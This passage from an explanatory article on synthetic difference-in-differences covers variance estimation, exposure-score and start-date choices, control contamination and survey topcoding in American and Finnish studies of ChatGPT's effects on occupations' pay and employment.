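| Little remaining bias | $B$ is far below $\sigma/\sqrt{N_{\text{tr}}T_{\text{post}}}$ | Benchmark of $0.032\sigma$ |
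| Limited serial correlation | The eigenvalues of the noise's covariance over time stay within fixed positive bounds | Unknown |

The systematic part of the outcomes is everything except noise and the effect itself. Lasting differences between occupations and month-to-month changes common to all of them account for two of the six ranks, so there can be up to four strong shocks that affect occupations unevenly, along with any number of weak ones.

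Limited serial correlation matters because the algorithm treats lasting patterns in past outcomes as responses to common shocks. Noise that lasts for years produces similar patterns, but these don't help predict future outcomes. The theorem also assumes that noise is independent across occupations and equally large in each, though Arkhangelsky and colleagues expect a similar result to hold when its size varies.

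The treated block in the Finnish panel is very far from small. Raising the ratio in the third row to 1 would take nearly 12 million control occupations. However, the condition concerns a limit, so no single panel can meet or break it, and a ratio of 1 is not a threshold. Even for California's cigarette tax, with one treated state and 12 treated years, the ratio is 0.02. *Small Samples and Short Panels* stresses that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the Finnish estimates could still be quite accurate.

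A larger treated block makes the confidence interval less trustworthy, because more treated observations reduce the noise but not the bias. A bias of $0.1\sigma$ is about a third of California's benchmark, $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$ or $0.29\sigma$, but three times the Finnish benchmark. Dropping treated occupations would bring the Finnish study closer to the theorem's conditions, but only by adding noise, which would make the bias relatively smaller without reducing it.

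The simulations in *Small Samples and Short Panels* show the same pattern. One set imitated survey data on teenagers' soda consumption in American cities, with five periods before treatment and one after. With 40 controls, going from one treated city to 25 cut the standard error from 0.404 to 0.110 standard deviations of the outcome. The bias grew in magnitude, from −0.055 to −0.086, and so rose from 14 percent of the standard error to 78 percent.

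A large treated block also makes the theorem's variance formula understate the variance. The formula counts only the treated occupations' noise because it assumes there are enough controls for their noise to average out. If both groups have the same number of occupations, all equally weighted, the controls add as much noise as the treated occupations, and the true standard error is about 40 percent larger than the formula gives. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by estimating the variance from the data.

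### Bootstrap, jackknife and placebo

The 95% confidence interval is $\hat\tau \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V}$, where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of $\hat\tau$. Arkhangelsky and colleagues offer three ways to compute $\hat V$.

The **bootstrap** imitates drawing a new set of occupations. From a panel of 92 occupations, the researcher draws 92 at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. Each one keeps its full history, which preserves any persistence in its noise. She discards a draw that contains only treated or only control occupations. Otherwise she chooses new unit and time weights and computes a new estimate $\hat\tau^{(b)}$. After $R$ draws,

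$$\hat V_{\text{boot}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{b=1}^{R}\Big(\hat\tau^{(b)} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{b'=1}^{R}\hat\tau^{(b')}\Big)^2$$

Kauhanen and Rouvinen used 1,000 bootstrap draws. The bootstrap is slow because every draw requires new weights, and it is unreliable when few occupations are treated. If only one is treated, every usable draw contains copies of that occupation, so the spread of the estimates does not measure how noisy it is.

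The **jackknife** is much faster because it keeps the original weights. The researcher removes one occupation, reruns the weighted regression on the rest, and repeats this for each of the $N$ occupations in turn:

$$\hat V_{\text{jack}} = \frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat\tau^{(-i)} - \hat\tau\big)^2$$

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* uses this estimator. It needs at least two treated units, because removing the only one leaves no treatment effect to estimate. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) recommends it over the bootstrap when there are few treated units. In that paper's simulations with a related fixed-effects estimator, both methods gave accurate variance estimates.

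For SDID, the jackknife tends to produce intervals that are too wide. Suppose the four-occupation example had a second, identical treated occupation. The data contain no noise, so the true variance is zero, but the jackknife standard error is 2.6. This is because removing any control leaves the others unable to balance the shock. The estimate moves from −1 to −1.67 without control A, −1.8 without B, and +1.67 without C. If the time weights had closed the shock gap, removing a control would not have changed the estimate. Arkhangelsky and colleagues prove that the jackknife is exact in large panels when the time weights predict the treated occupations' later outcomes well and the effect is the same for all of them. If effects differ between occupations, the jackknife treats the differences as noise.

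The **placebo** method works even with a single treated occupation. The researcher sets the treated occupations aside, picks $N_{\text{tr}}$ controls at random, and pretends that ChatGPT affected only them. She computes an SDID estimate for these placebo occupations using the remaining controls, repeats this many times, and takes the variance of the estimates. *Predictor Selection for Synthetic Controls* (2022) uses a version with one placebo unit at a time, and notes that it is valid only if treated and control units have the same noise distribution. With one treated occupation, this assumption is unavoidable because the researcher cannot separate that occupation's noise from ChatGPT's effect on it.

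The placebo method also needs more controls than treated occupations. In a panel with 46 of each, assigning a false treatment to 46 controls leaves none to compare them with. Splitting occupations at the median causes the same problem, so studies that do this must use the bootstrap or the jackknife.

*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, finds no consensus on how to measure uncertainty in synthetic control settings. An older placebo method ranks the real estimate among the placebo estimates without estimating a variance. Doudchenko and Imbens suggest applying the same idea to false start dates. *Sequential Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2024) uses a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every unit a random positive weight instead of drawing some units and omitting others, so no draw can lose all its treated units.

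Conformal inference measures uncertainty by comparing the prediction errors after the start date with those before it. Its p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the total number of periods. A study with annual data from 2015 to 2025 has 11 periods, so it could never reject a zero effect at the 5 percent level. *Small Samples and Short Panels* found that in simulations with fewer than 20 periods, conformal intervals for augmented synthetic control contained the true effect every time, so they cannot be used to detect an effect.

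### How often the intervals contain the truth

Coverage is the share of simulations in which the interval contains the true effect, and it should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval. The 2020 draft by Arkhangelsky and colleagues reports coverage for the false laws, which have no effect. Unless otherwise noted in the row, ten states or countries have the false treatment for ten years.

| Simulated data | SDID, bootstrap | SDID, jackknife | SDID, placebo | DiD, bootstrap |
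|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wages | 95% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Hours worked | 96% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Unemployment rate | 96% | 91% | 93% | 68% |
| Log wages, one treated year | 96% | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Log wages, one treated state | – | – | 95% | – |
| Log GDP, by democracy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 49% |

The bootstrap does best. The jackknife's coverage falls to 90 or 91 percent in three rows, although in theory its intervals should, if anything, be too wide in large panels. Each figure comes from 400 simulations, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

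DiD's low coverage for unemployment and GDP comes from bias, which the standard error leaves out. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, the standard error is correct and $b$ is the bias divided by the standard error, then

$$\text{coverage} = \Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage is 92 percent when the bias is half a standard error, 83 percent when the two are equal, and 48 percent when the bias is twice as large.

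This problem can affect SDID too. When Athey and colleagues repeated the unemployment simulation, SDID's bias was 0.156, more than twice the 0.070 in the draft. Given their bias and root-mean-square error, a correct standard error would give coverage of about 81 percent. The draft's coverage of 96 percent is therefore probably too high for studies of unemployment.

With one treated unit, the placebo method also needs a fair number of controls. In the soda simulations, its coverage was about 87 percent with six or ten controls and about 95 percent with 25 or more. With 25 treated cities and 40 controls, coverage was 96 percent, which is surprising because the estimate's bias was 78 percent of its standard error. The likely explanation is that the method also overestimated the standard error. Picking 25 false treated cities from the 40 controls leaves only 15 controls, so the false estimates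 are noisier than the real one. With equal weights and independent noise, this makes the standard error about 28 percent too large, which is enough to offset the bias.

*Small Samples and Short Panels* also reports a fault in the synthdid software. The version used in the paper gave standard errors far below the true spread of the estimates. The paper traces the problem to the starting settings of the optimisation in the placebo method. Its simulations use corrected settings, but other studies that relied on the original ones may report confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

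### Small occupations and related occupations

Noise is rarely equal across occupations. In a survey, the average pay of an occupation with 25 respondents has twice the standard error of one with 100. The placebo method estimates noise from the control occupations, so if the treated occupation has 25 respondents and every control has 100, the estimated standard error is about half the correct size. A 95 percent interval then contains the truth only about two thirds of the time. If the treated occupation is larger than the controls, the interval is too wide.

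The Finnish records cover all wage earners, so they have no sampling error, but small occupations still fluctuate as people come and go. For employment, large occupations can fluctuate more than small ones, because Kauhanen and Rouvinen measure it as a head count and large occupations usually gain and lose more people in a month. If there are enough treated occupations, the bootstrap and the jackknife cope better with unequal noise because they resample or remove treated occupations as well as untreated ones.

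None of the three estimators copes with noise that related occupations share. Suppose there are 46 treated and 46 equally weighted control occupations, and the noise in any two occupations within the same group has a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$. The variance of each group's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{46}\big(1 + 45\rho\big) = 5.5 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{46}$$

The bootstrap and the jackknife estimate noise from the differences between occupations in the same group. Those differences don't include movements the whole group shares, so the estimated variance is only about $0.9\,\sigma^2/46$ for each group. The true standard error is nearly two and a half times the reported one, and coverage is about 57 percent. The placebo method also understates shared noise, because it chooses placebo occupations at random and so rarely gets a group as closely related as software developers, testers and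 web designers.

The coverage simulations could not reveal this problem, because their noise was independent across states and countries. They are more informative about persistence from year to year. The wage and unemployment noise had almost no persistence, but the GDP noise was strongly persistent and coverage was still about 95 percent. Noise in monthly data on occupations may well be persistent too. If its correlation were 0.8 between neighbouring months and faded steadily as months grew further apart, 21 months would carry about as much information as three independent ones.

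Noise shared among exposed occupations is hard to distinguish from a common shock that the weights failed to balance, and the reported interval accounts for neither. The Finnish wage estimate was significant at the 1 percent level in 2024 but not in the published version, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (2025), which covers two years after the release. Either a fading effect or an interval that was too narrow from the start could explain the change.

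A researcher can allow for shared noise by resampling whole groups of occupations instead of single ones. But the international classification used in the Finnish data has only ten top-level groups, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen name two, professionals and technicians, as the most exposed. Resampling at that level would again leave too few treated units.

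## Which choices must a researcher make when the units are occupations?

When the units are occupations, the researcher must choose the exposure score, the start date, the controls and the outcome. A different reasonable choice can change the size of an estimate or even its sign, and a confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty.

### The exposure score

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ran the same DiD regression with ten exposure scores to see how much the score matters. They used 13.1 million American survey records from 2015 to 2024 and counted 2023 and 2024 as the years after ChatGPT's release. Their scores came from conversations with Claude or with Microsoft Copilot (the general chatbot, not GitHub's coding tool). The composite in the table combines Claude conversations with the Eloundou ratings, while the other Claude scores are each occupation's share of conversations.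 Each figure is the change associated with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Exposure score | Employment (points) | Labour-force participation (points) | Weekly pay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumers, December 2024 | −0.116 | +0.005 | −0.445 |
| Claude, consumers, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.126 | −0.322 |
| Claude, businesses, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.032 | −0.165 |
| Claude composite | −0.139 | +0.056 | −0.355 |
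| Claude composite, reweighted | −0.010 | +0.028 | +0.204 |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.028 | +0.009 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | +0.026 | −0.681 |

All ten employment estimates are negative. Yin and Ogut report that the largest is 1.9 times the smallest, but this is true only without the two reweighted scores.

The scores differ partly because the platforms have different users. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones. The ranking also changes over time, and 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking by consumer conversations between December 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the employment estimate nearly doubled with plain conversation shares but shrank from −0.113 to −0.083 with the composite.

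Yin and Ogut stress that consumer and business conversations give employment estimates of opposite sign, but this happened only with the composite, and none of the positive business estimates was statistically significant. The researchers also clustered their standard errors by state, although exposure varies by occupation, so noise shared by everyone in an occupation could make all these estimates less certain than they look. Six of the ten scores failed the full check for earlier trends. The table is therefore better evidence that the choice of score affects the estimates than that AI reduced employment.

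Yin and Ogut reweight each score by dividing it by the ratio of the occupation's share of conversations to its share of employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries as the most exposed occupations. The composite's estimate shrinks from −0.139 to −0.010, which Yin and Ogut attribute to Claude's unrepresentative users. But reweighting lowers the score of any occupation whose workers use Claude unusually often, even if those workers do rely on AI more. In a separate survey, workers in occupations with a disproportionately large share of conversations did report more AI use, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39, so reweighting may also remove real exposure.

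### Where to cut a continuous score

SDID compares a treated group with a control group, so the researcher must choose a cutoff in the exposure score. *Bridging Binarization* (Lee, Hubbard and Schuler, 2024) shows that such a comparison contrasts a world where every unit's exposure is above the cutoff with one where every unit's exposure is below it, keeping the current relative frequency of the values on each side. The effect therefore depends on where the cutoff falls and how the scores are distributed around it.

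Suppose ten occupations have exposures of 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and AI lowers each occupation's employment by 10 percent times its exposure. A split at the median compares a group with an average exposure of 0.27 to one with an average of 0.014 and gives an effect of −2.6 percent. Comparing only the highest with the lowest gives −6 percent. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different gaps in exposure. Chen and colleagues split similarly distributed scores at the median. Zero is the most common score and most of the others are fairly low, so their treated group includes occupations with few exposed tasks.

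Comparing only the most and least exposed occupations can keep most of the information in the exposure scores. The following figures assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, the effect is proportional to exposure, and noise is independent and equally large in every occupation. A split at the median keeps 64 percent of the information in the full score. Comparing the top and bottom tenths, as Kauhanen and Rouvinen do, keeps 62 percent with only a fifth of the occupations, because the gap in exposure is more than twice as wide. Comparing the top and bottom 27 percent keeps 81 percent. With SDID, however, using only the extremes leaves fewer controls for matching, and the least exposed occupations may also have pasts least similar to those of the most exposed.

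### Using the score without cutting it

Ordinary DiD can use the continuous score directly, but interpreting the result usually takes a stronger assumption. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant’Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, write $ATT(d|g)$ for the average effect that exposure $d$ would have on occupations whose actual exposure is $g$. If parallel trends holds, comparing occupations with high exposure $h$ and low exposure $l$ gives

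$$ATT(h|h) - ATT(l|l) = \underbrace{ATT(h|h) - ATT(l|h)}_{\text{effect of more exposure}} + \underbrace{ATT(l|h) - ATT(l|l)}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Suppose AI lowers employment by 5 percent among programmers, whose exposure is 0.6, and by 1 percent among cashiers, whose exposure is 0.2. If programmers' exposure were also 0.2, their employment would fall by 3 percent. Comparing the two occupations, DiD gives an estimate of −4 percentage points, but raising programmers' exposure from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers their employment by only 2 points. The other 2 points arise because AI would affect programmers more than cashiers even at the same exposure.

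Strong parallel trends rules out this bias. It assumes that, at a given exposure, exposed occupations would on average have changed as much as the occupations that actually had that exposure. Event studies cannot test this assumption because no occupation had been affected before the release, whatever its exposure.

The usual regression on a continuous score also weights occupations oddly. It compares occupations with above-average exposure to those with below-average exposure, and gives more weight to those further from the average. When Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 reform of American hospital payments, they compared all affected hospitals with unaffected ones and found an effect of 18 percent, 1.5 times the regression estimate.

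That comparison needs some unaffected units. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that reach everyone to different degrees, such as a national minimum wage. Units with a dose close to zero can serve as controls, and the method uses the data to choose how close the dose must be. In an application to an investment tax break, only 12 of 2,954 counties were unaffected. Including the nearly unaffected counties as controls gave an effect on employment about twice as large as the regression estimate. If no unit has a dose near zero, parallel trends alone is compatible with an average effect of any size, and researchers need further assumptions even to learn its sign.

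The relevant dose is how much AI affected the occupation. Many occupations have a score of zero in the Claude data, but people in them may still use AI, so these occupations are not necessarily untreated.

### One start date or several

With a single start date, the average effect after that date combines the effects of weak early models and strong later ones. Suppose AI had no effect on employment in exposed occupations through September 2025 and lowered it by 5 percent from October. A study covering December 2022 to August 2026 would include 34 months with no effect and 11 with one, and would estimate an average effect of −1.2 percent. A study with data ending in August 2025, like that of Chen and colleagues, would find no effect.

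Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, chose a later date, 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. The release made it easier to hand long tasks to AI agents, models that work through several steps and use other software. The researchers used data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to hundreds of models. Responses that ended with a call to an external tool accounted for 8.5 percent of tokens (pieces of text) in September 2025, 21.5 percent in December 2025 and 76.8 percent in September 2026. Token shares weight agents heavily because they process more text. In a sample from mid-2026, agent and coding tasks used two thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of requests.

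The study compares companies instead of occupations and does not use SDID. For each of 1,784 listed companies, the researchers estimated how closely its share price had moved with weekly growth in agentic tokens. After the release, growth in job postings over six months was 4.7 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of this measure, and 3.3 percent lower when they compared postings for the same occupation. The declines were concentrated in non-senior jobs. From January 2024 until the release, the differences were not statistically significant in any month.

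Share prices measure exposure indirectly, and each estimate uses only about 26 weeks of data, so unrelated news could have affected it. The result is also relative. After nine months, postings had risen by about 7.1 percent at the least exposed quarter of companies and fallen by about 1.3 percent at the most exposed quarter, so much of the gap came from growth at the least exposed companies.

An SDID study of occupations that used September 2025 as the start date would estimate only the additional effect of agents. The nearly three years after ChatGPT's release would fall in the pre-treatment period, so the unit weights would be fitted to outcomes that already included any effects from those years.

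A researcher could instead give occupations different start dates. Programmers might start in June 2022, when GitHub's Copilot became publicly available, and other exposed occupations in November 2022. The staggered version of SDID by Clarke and colleagues would then average the separate effects $\hat\tau_a$ of the cohorts, or groups with the same start date:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_a \frac{N_a T_a}{\sum_b N_b T_b}\,\hat\tau_a$$

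where $N_a$ is the number of occupations in the cohort and $T_a$ the number of months after its start date. Suppose the effect is −6 percent for four programming occupations over 39 months and −1 percent for 96 others over 34 months. The overall estimate is −1.2 percent, which almost hides what happened to programmers, so it is worth reporting each cohort separately.

*Sequential Synthetic Difference in Differences* proposes another version of SDID, which applies the method repeatedly to aggregated data. In large samples from a latent factor model, it performs as well as a regression run by someone who already knows the pattern of the common shocks.

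Staggered treatment dates can bias the estimate because units may adopt a treatment in response to their own past outcomes, as *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (2023) warns. If employers adopt AI in an occupation just after a temporary $40 jump in weekly pay, pay will fall back by $40 anyway, and AI will seem to have reduced it. Using ChatGPT's release date for every occupation avoids this problem because employers did not choose that date.

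### Controls that also use AI

Workers in control occupations use AI too. Yin and Ogut reproduce results from a December 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who asked American workers whether they had used generative AI at work in the past month. The share who had was 47.9 percent in computing and mathematical occupations, 20.4 percent in blue-collar work, and 11.9 percent in personal services, which include care work and food service. It was only 18.5 percent in office and administrative support, even though Eloundou and colleagues rate those occupations as far more exposed than construction.

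If a share $s_T$ of treated workers and a share $s_C$ of control workers use AI, and it changes their outcomes by $e_T$ and $e_C$, the difference in effects that DiD recovers is

$$s_T e_T - s_C e_C$$

Suppose AI raises weekly pay by $50 for everyone who uses it and has no effect on anyone else.

| Treated group | Control group | True average effect on the treated | DiD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
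| Computing | Personal services | $23.95 | $18.00 |
| Computing | Blue-collar | $23.95 | $13.75 |
| Office support | Blue-collar | $9.25 | −$0.95 |

With blue-collar controls, DiD underestimates the effect on computing workers by more than two fifths. Its estimate for office support has the wrong sign because the controls use AI slightly more than the treated group does.

Dividing the estimate by the difference in use can correct this. For computing and personal services, $18 divided by 0.36 is $50, the true effect on each user. But *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when use has also grown among the controls, this calculation requires the effect on new users to be the same in both groups. If AI raised pay by only $20 for users in personal services, the calculation would give $60 for computing workers instead of $50.

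When displaced workers move into control occupations, SDID can overstate job losses even more than DiD does. Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs in a treated occupation, and everyone who loses a job moves into one of ten equally large control occupations. With equal weights, average employment in the controls rises by 0.1 percent, so DiD estimates a change of −1.1 percent instead of −1 percent. But people often move between similar occupations, where employment may have followed similar paths before AI's effects began. If SDID therefore gives the receiving occupation half the weight, the estimate becomes −1.5 percent.

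SDID may also give more weight to controls with relatively high AI use, since the occupations whose past trends were most like the treated group's may be those just below the exposure cutoff. A researcher can drop occupations near the cutoff, along with those that commonly hire people leaving treated occupations. This reduces contamination of the control group but may remove the controls that best match the treated group's past trends.

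### Dollars or percentages

A researcher must choose whether to measure pay in dollars or in logarithms. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect, and pay grows by 5 percent both in a treated occupation that pays $1,000 a week and in a control occupation that pays $500. The DiD estimate is then $25 in dollars but zero in logarithms. If pay had instead risen by $50 in both, the estimate in logarithms would be a false loss of nearly 5 percent.

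SDID can correct the estimate in dollars if some control occupations had similar dollar growth in the past. But suppose pay grows by 5 percent a year everywhere, the treated occupation pays $1,000 a week, and the controls pay between $400 and $800. In the first year, pay rises by $50 in the treated occupation and by $20 to $40 in the controls, so no weighted average of the controls can match the treated occupation. Even if all the weight goes to the best-paid control, a false effect of $10 remains after one year, and it grows with time. The same problem arises with head counts when a treated occupation is much larger than any control.

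Logs are often impossible for unemployment, because a small occupation may have no unemployed respondents in a given month and zero has no logarithm.

Changes in how a survey records pay can also look like an effect of AI. In April 2024, the American survey that Chen and colleagues use replaced its fixed cap on recorded earnings, $2,884 a week, with the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. If that average was $4,500, mean recorded pay would rise by $162 a week in an occupation where 10 percent of workers earn more than the old cap, but by only $16 where 1 percent do. Exposed occupations tend to pay more, so the change would probably widen the recorded pay gap between them and other occupations. Weights based on earlier data can't prevent this, because the change came after ChatGPT's release.

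### Seasons, new codes and missing months

Month constants remove only the seasonal changes that affect every occupation equally. Suppose unemployment in all control occupations is one percentage point lower from September to November than in the rest of the year, while unemployment in treated occupations has no seasonal pattern. Chen and colleagues' later period has 33 months, six of them from September to November. If the time weights are all on September to November 2022, unemployment in the controls appears to rise by 0.82 points, and the estimate is −0.82 even though AI had no effect. With equal weights on complete earlier years, the error is only −0.07.

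The time weights cannot detect a seasonal change that all controls share, because their intercept absorbs it. Unit weights can help only if some controls have seasonal patterns like the treated group's. It is safer to remove each occupation's usual seasonal pattern before choosing the weights.

Statistical agencies also revise their lists of occupations. When an agency splits a code in two, employment under the old code drops suddenly even though nobody has changed jobs. Researchers link different lists with a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes, but some occupations have no clear match. Five of Yin and Ogut's scores required a crosswalk, which kept only 65.9 percent of the sample. Of the people it dropped, 47 percent had a university degree, compared with 31 percent of those it kept. The losses were therefore concentrated in skilled occupations, where exposure is often high.

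SDID needs a balanced panel, with no months missing, but survey data often have gaps. In the survey that Chen and colleagues use, households report earnings only in the fourth and eighth of their eight monthly interviews, so about a quarter of the sample reports them each month. If an occupation averages five earnings reports a month, and reports arrive independently, a given month has a 0.7 percent chance of having none, and the chance that all 188 months from January 2010 to August 2025 have at least one is only 28 percent. With ten reports a month, the chance of having no gaps is 99 percent. Requiring a balanced panel can thus remove most small occupations while keeping nearly all large ones. Combining months into quarters would keep more small occupations but leave fewer periods for choosing the weights.

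### One estimate or one per occupation

Chen and colleagues reduce these losses by running SDID separately for each treated occupation, using only the controls that form a balanced panel with it. They then average the estimates. The separate estimates also show how effects differ between occupations, which a single pooled estimate does not show.

A pooled estimate only has to match the average path of the treated occupations, which is easier than matching each one. In the four-occupation example, the controls have loadings of 0, 1 and 3 on a common shock. If two treated occupations have loadings of 4 and 2, their average is 3, so a pooled estimate can match it exactly with control C. Separate estimates can match the occupation with a loading of 2, but not the one with a loading of 4, because no weighted average of the controls exceeds 3. If the shock is 2 units higher after the release than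 in the baseline period, the estimate for the occupation with a loading of 4 is wrong by 2 thousand jobs, and the average of the two estimates is wrong by 1 thousand.

However, a good match to the average can hide poor matches to individual occupations. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (*Synthetic Controls with Staggered Adoption*, 2019) show that the possible error in a synthetic control estimate of the average effect depends on both kinds of mismatch, and that choosing weights to reduce only one can cause bias. They propose "partially pooled" weights, which minimise a combination of the two.

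Pooling also strengthens the ridge penalty in SDID, because the penalty parameter $\zeta$ grows with the fourth root of the number of treated occupations. With 100 treated occupations, $\zeta$ is about 3.2 times as large in a pooled estimate as in separate estimates that use the same controls and months. Separate estimates therefore tend to put their weight on fewer controls, which allows a closer match to each occupation's past but makes the comparison noisier.

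## What have the American and Finnish studies found?

Chen and colleagues used SDID on American survey data, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen used it on Finnish tax records. Neither study found a clear effect of ChatGPT's release on unemployment or employment in exposed occupations. Both found higher pay. However, the Finnish gain was no longer significant in the published version, and a change in how the American survey records high earnings could explain much of the American gain.

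| | United States | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Household survey | Register of all wage earners |
| Months before and after the release | 155 and 33 | 47 and 21 |
| Treated occupations | Above-median share of tasks in Claude conversations | Top tenth of the complementarity-adjusted Felten index |
| Control occupations | All others | Bottom tenth of the same index |
| Estimation | Separately for each treated occupation, then averaged | One pooled estimate |
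| Pay | Weekly earnings, in January 2010 dollars | Total monthly earnings, in euros |
| Jobs | Unemployment rate | Number of employees |

### American unemployment

In the two years before ChatGPT's release, unemployment averaged 4.1 percent in exposed occupations and 5.8 percent in the controls. DiD gives an increase of 1.2 percentage points in exposed occupations after the release, with a standard error of 0.2. Chen and colleagues don't believe this estimate, because of the earlier drift in their event study. With SDID the increase is only 0.2 points.

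The long baseline probably explains most of the difference. The data begin in January 2010, soon after the Great Recession, and include the pandemic. Both events raised unemployment more among builders and waiters than among office workers, so the gap between the groups was unusually wide in those years. Suppose the gap averaged 2.7 points over all the months before ChatGPT's release and 1.5 points afterward. DiD would count the 1.2-point drop as an effect of ChatGPT, although the gap had already shrunk to 1.7 points in the two years before the release. In the factor model, the control occupations load more heavily on the business cycle, which SDID can partly offset.

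The estimates for individual occupations are tightly clustered around zero, with some modest increases and decreases. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they split exposure into automation, where people hand a task over to Claude, and augmentation, where people work on it with Claude.

Unemployment is a poor measure of some of the effects people worry about. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never worked don't count towards any occupation. People who stop looking for work don't count either. Chen and colleagues conclude that the labour market adjusted more through wages than through employment, but they measured unemployment, which can stay flat while employment falls if firms hire fewer beginners.

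### Higher American pay

DiD and SDID give similar increases in weekly earnings: $96, with a standard error of $20, and $89 respectively. Consumer prices rose by about half between January 2010 and August 2025, so $89 is worth roughly $130 in 2025 prices. Chen and colleagues suggest that pay rose because AI made exposed workers more productive, and employers' demand for them grew faster than the number of qualified people. Other American researchers, using a different design, have found that pay fell.

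The estimate of $89 a week is very large for a technology that many people in exposed occupations weren't yet using. If those occupations paid an average of $1,000 a week in 2010 dollars, it amounts to a raise of about 9 percent. If 40 percent of their workers used AI and only those workers gained, their pay would have had to rise by about 22 percent in under three years.

The SDID estimate is also hard to reconcile with the raw figures. Between December 2022 and August 2025, average weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the less exposed half. The gap therefore widened by about $45 by the end of the period, which is half of SDID's estimate of the *average* effect over the whole period. DiD can produce a larger number because it compares the later months with all the earlier months since 2010, including years when the gap was smaller. SDID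 must have used either an earlier baseline or controls whose pay grew more slowly than the average control's. Earnings in any single month are noisy, so the raw figures might also understate the widening.

Chen and colleagues' printed formulas for the weights leave out both intercepts and the penalty. The standard software includes all three, and the printed formulas may just be simplified. If the researchers did compute the weights as printed, the controls would have to match each exposed occupation's level of pay, and the time weights would favour months before the release when real pay was about as high as it was afterwards. Real pay fell during 2022, so these need not be the last months before the release. Leaving out the penalty would also be a serious problem, because many occupations have few earnings reports in any month and the algorithm could give all the weight to one or two controls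 whose noise happened to match.

### A new cap on recorded earnings

The American pay estimate also covers the period when the survey changed how it records high earnings, as described earlier. The old cap of $2,884.61 a week stayed fixed while pay grew, so by 2022 it applied to about 7.5 percent of workers, according to the Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026). The Census Bureau's *2023 Current Population Survey User Note* gives a lower figure of 4 to 5 percent.

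The Chicago Fed calculates that the new top value, the mean pay of the top 3 percent, has averaged $9,335 a week, more than three times the old cap and about twice the $4,500 in the earlier example. According to IPUMS, which distributes the survey data, the change applied from April 2023 to households in their fourth monthly interview, about half of those that report earnings. From April 2024 it applied to everyone who reports earnings.

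Any public version of the data that runs to August 2025 crosses this break. IPUMS ended its older series of weekly earnings in March 2023, and the replacement includes the new values. The newer averages are more accurate but aren't comparable with the older ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share $p_T$ of treated workers and a share $p_C$ of control workers receive the new top value, the false effect in current dollars is

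$$(p_T - p_C) \times (\$9{,}335 - \$2{,}885)$$

Each percentage point of difference between the shares adds $64.50 a week, or $44 in the January 2010 dollars that Chen and colleagues use, because prices had by then risen about 45 percent. The new rule covered nobody in the first four months after ChatGPT's release, half the sample in the next 12 and everyone in the last 17. Averaged over all 33 months, each percentage point therefore adds about $31 a week.

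Suppose 2.5 percent of workers in exposed occupations and 0.5 percent in the others received the top value. The false effect would be $62. Workers who earn between the old cap and the new one add to it, because the survey now shows their actual earnings. In April 2024, the Atlanta Fed (2024) could see uncapped weekly earnings above $4,000. If another 8 percent of exposed workers and 3 percent of controls were between the two caps, earning $3,400 on average, they would add about $12. The two groups together would account for $74 of the estimated $89. These shares are invented, but they roughly match the Chicago Fed's national figure for workers above the old cap.

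The old cap may also have made SDID's match worse. As pay grew, the cap hid more and more of the raises in exposed occupations. Their recorded pay therefore grew too slowly, and the unit weights would favour controls with similarly slow growth. If Chen and colleagues matched on levels, however, the weights would favour well-paid controls such as airline pilots. Recorded pay in those occupations would also have jumped, making the false effect smaller.

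The Chicago Fed's comparison suggests the distortion is large. Average real pay among the best-paid quarter of workers appeared to grow by as much as 17 percent a year in late 2024, but by much less with the old cap. Growth in *median* pay within the same quarter was fairly steady and depended much less on the cap. Chen and colleagues saw earnings in exposed occupations rise sharply in 2024 and 2025, when the new rule was coming into full effect. AI use was also rising then, so the timing doesn't show whether the rule change explains the increase.

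The Atlanta Fed stopped updating its wage tracker in May 2024 because it was worried about the change. It built a consistent series by applying the stricter of the old and new caps throughout, found that it nearly matched the original, and resumed publication. This result is reassuring only for measures like the tracker, which takes the median of individual workers' raises and excludes capped earnings.

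### How to check the American result

The simplest remedy is to apply one cap to all months. The Census Bureau advises working with the lowest cap in the period under study, and IPUMS's *Topcoding of Usual Hourly Earnings* extends this advice to comparisons across the change in rules. For weekly pay, that would mean recording any amount above $2,884.61 as $2,884.61 through August 2025. Pay would be comparable again, but the data would still miss raises at the top, so a real gain in exposed occupations could look too small.

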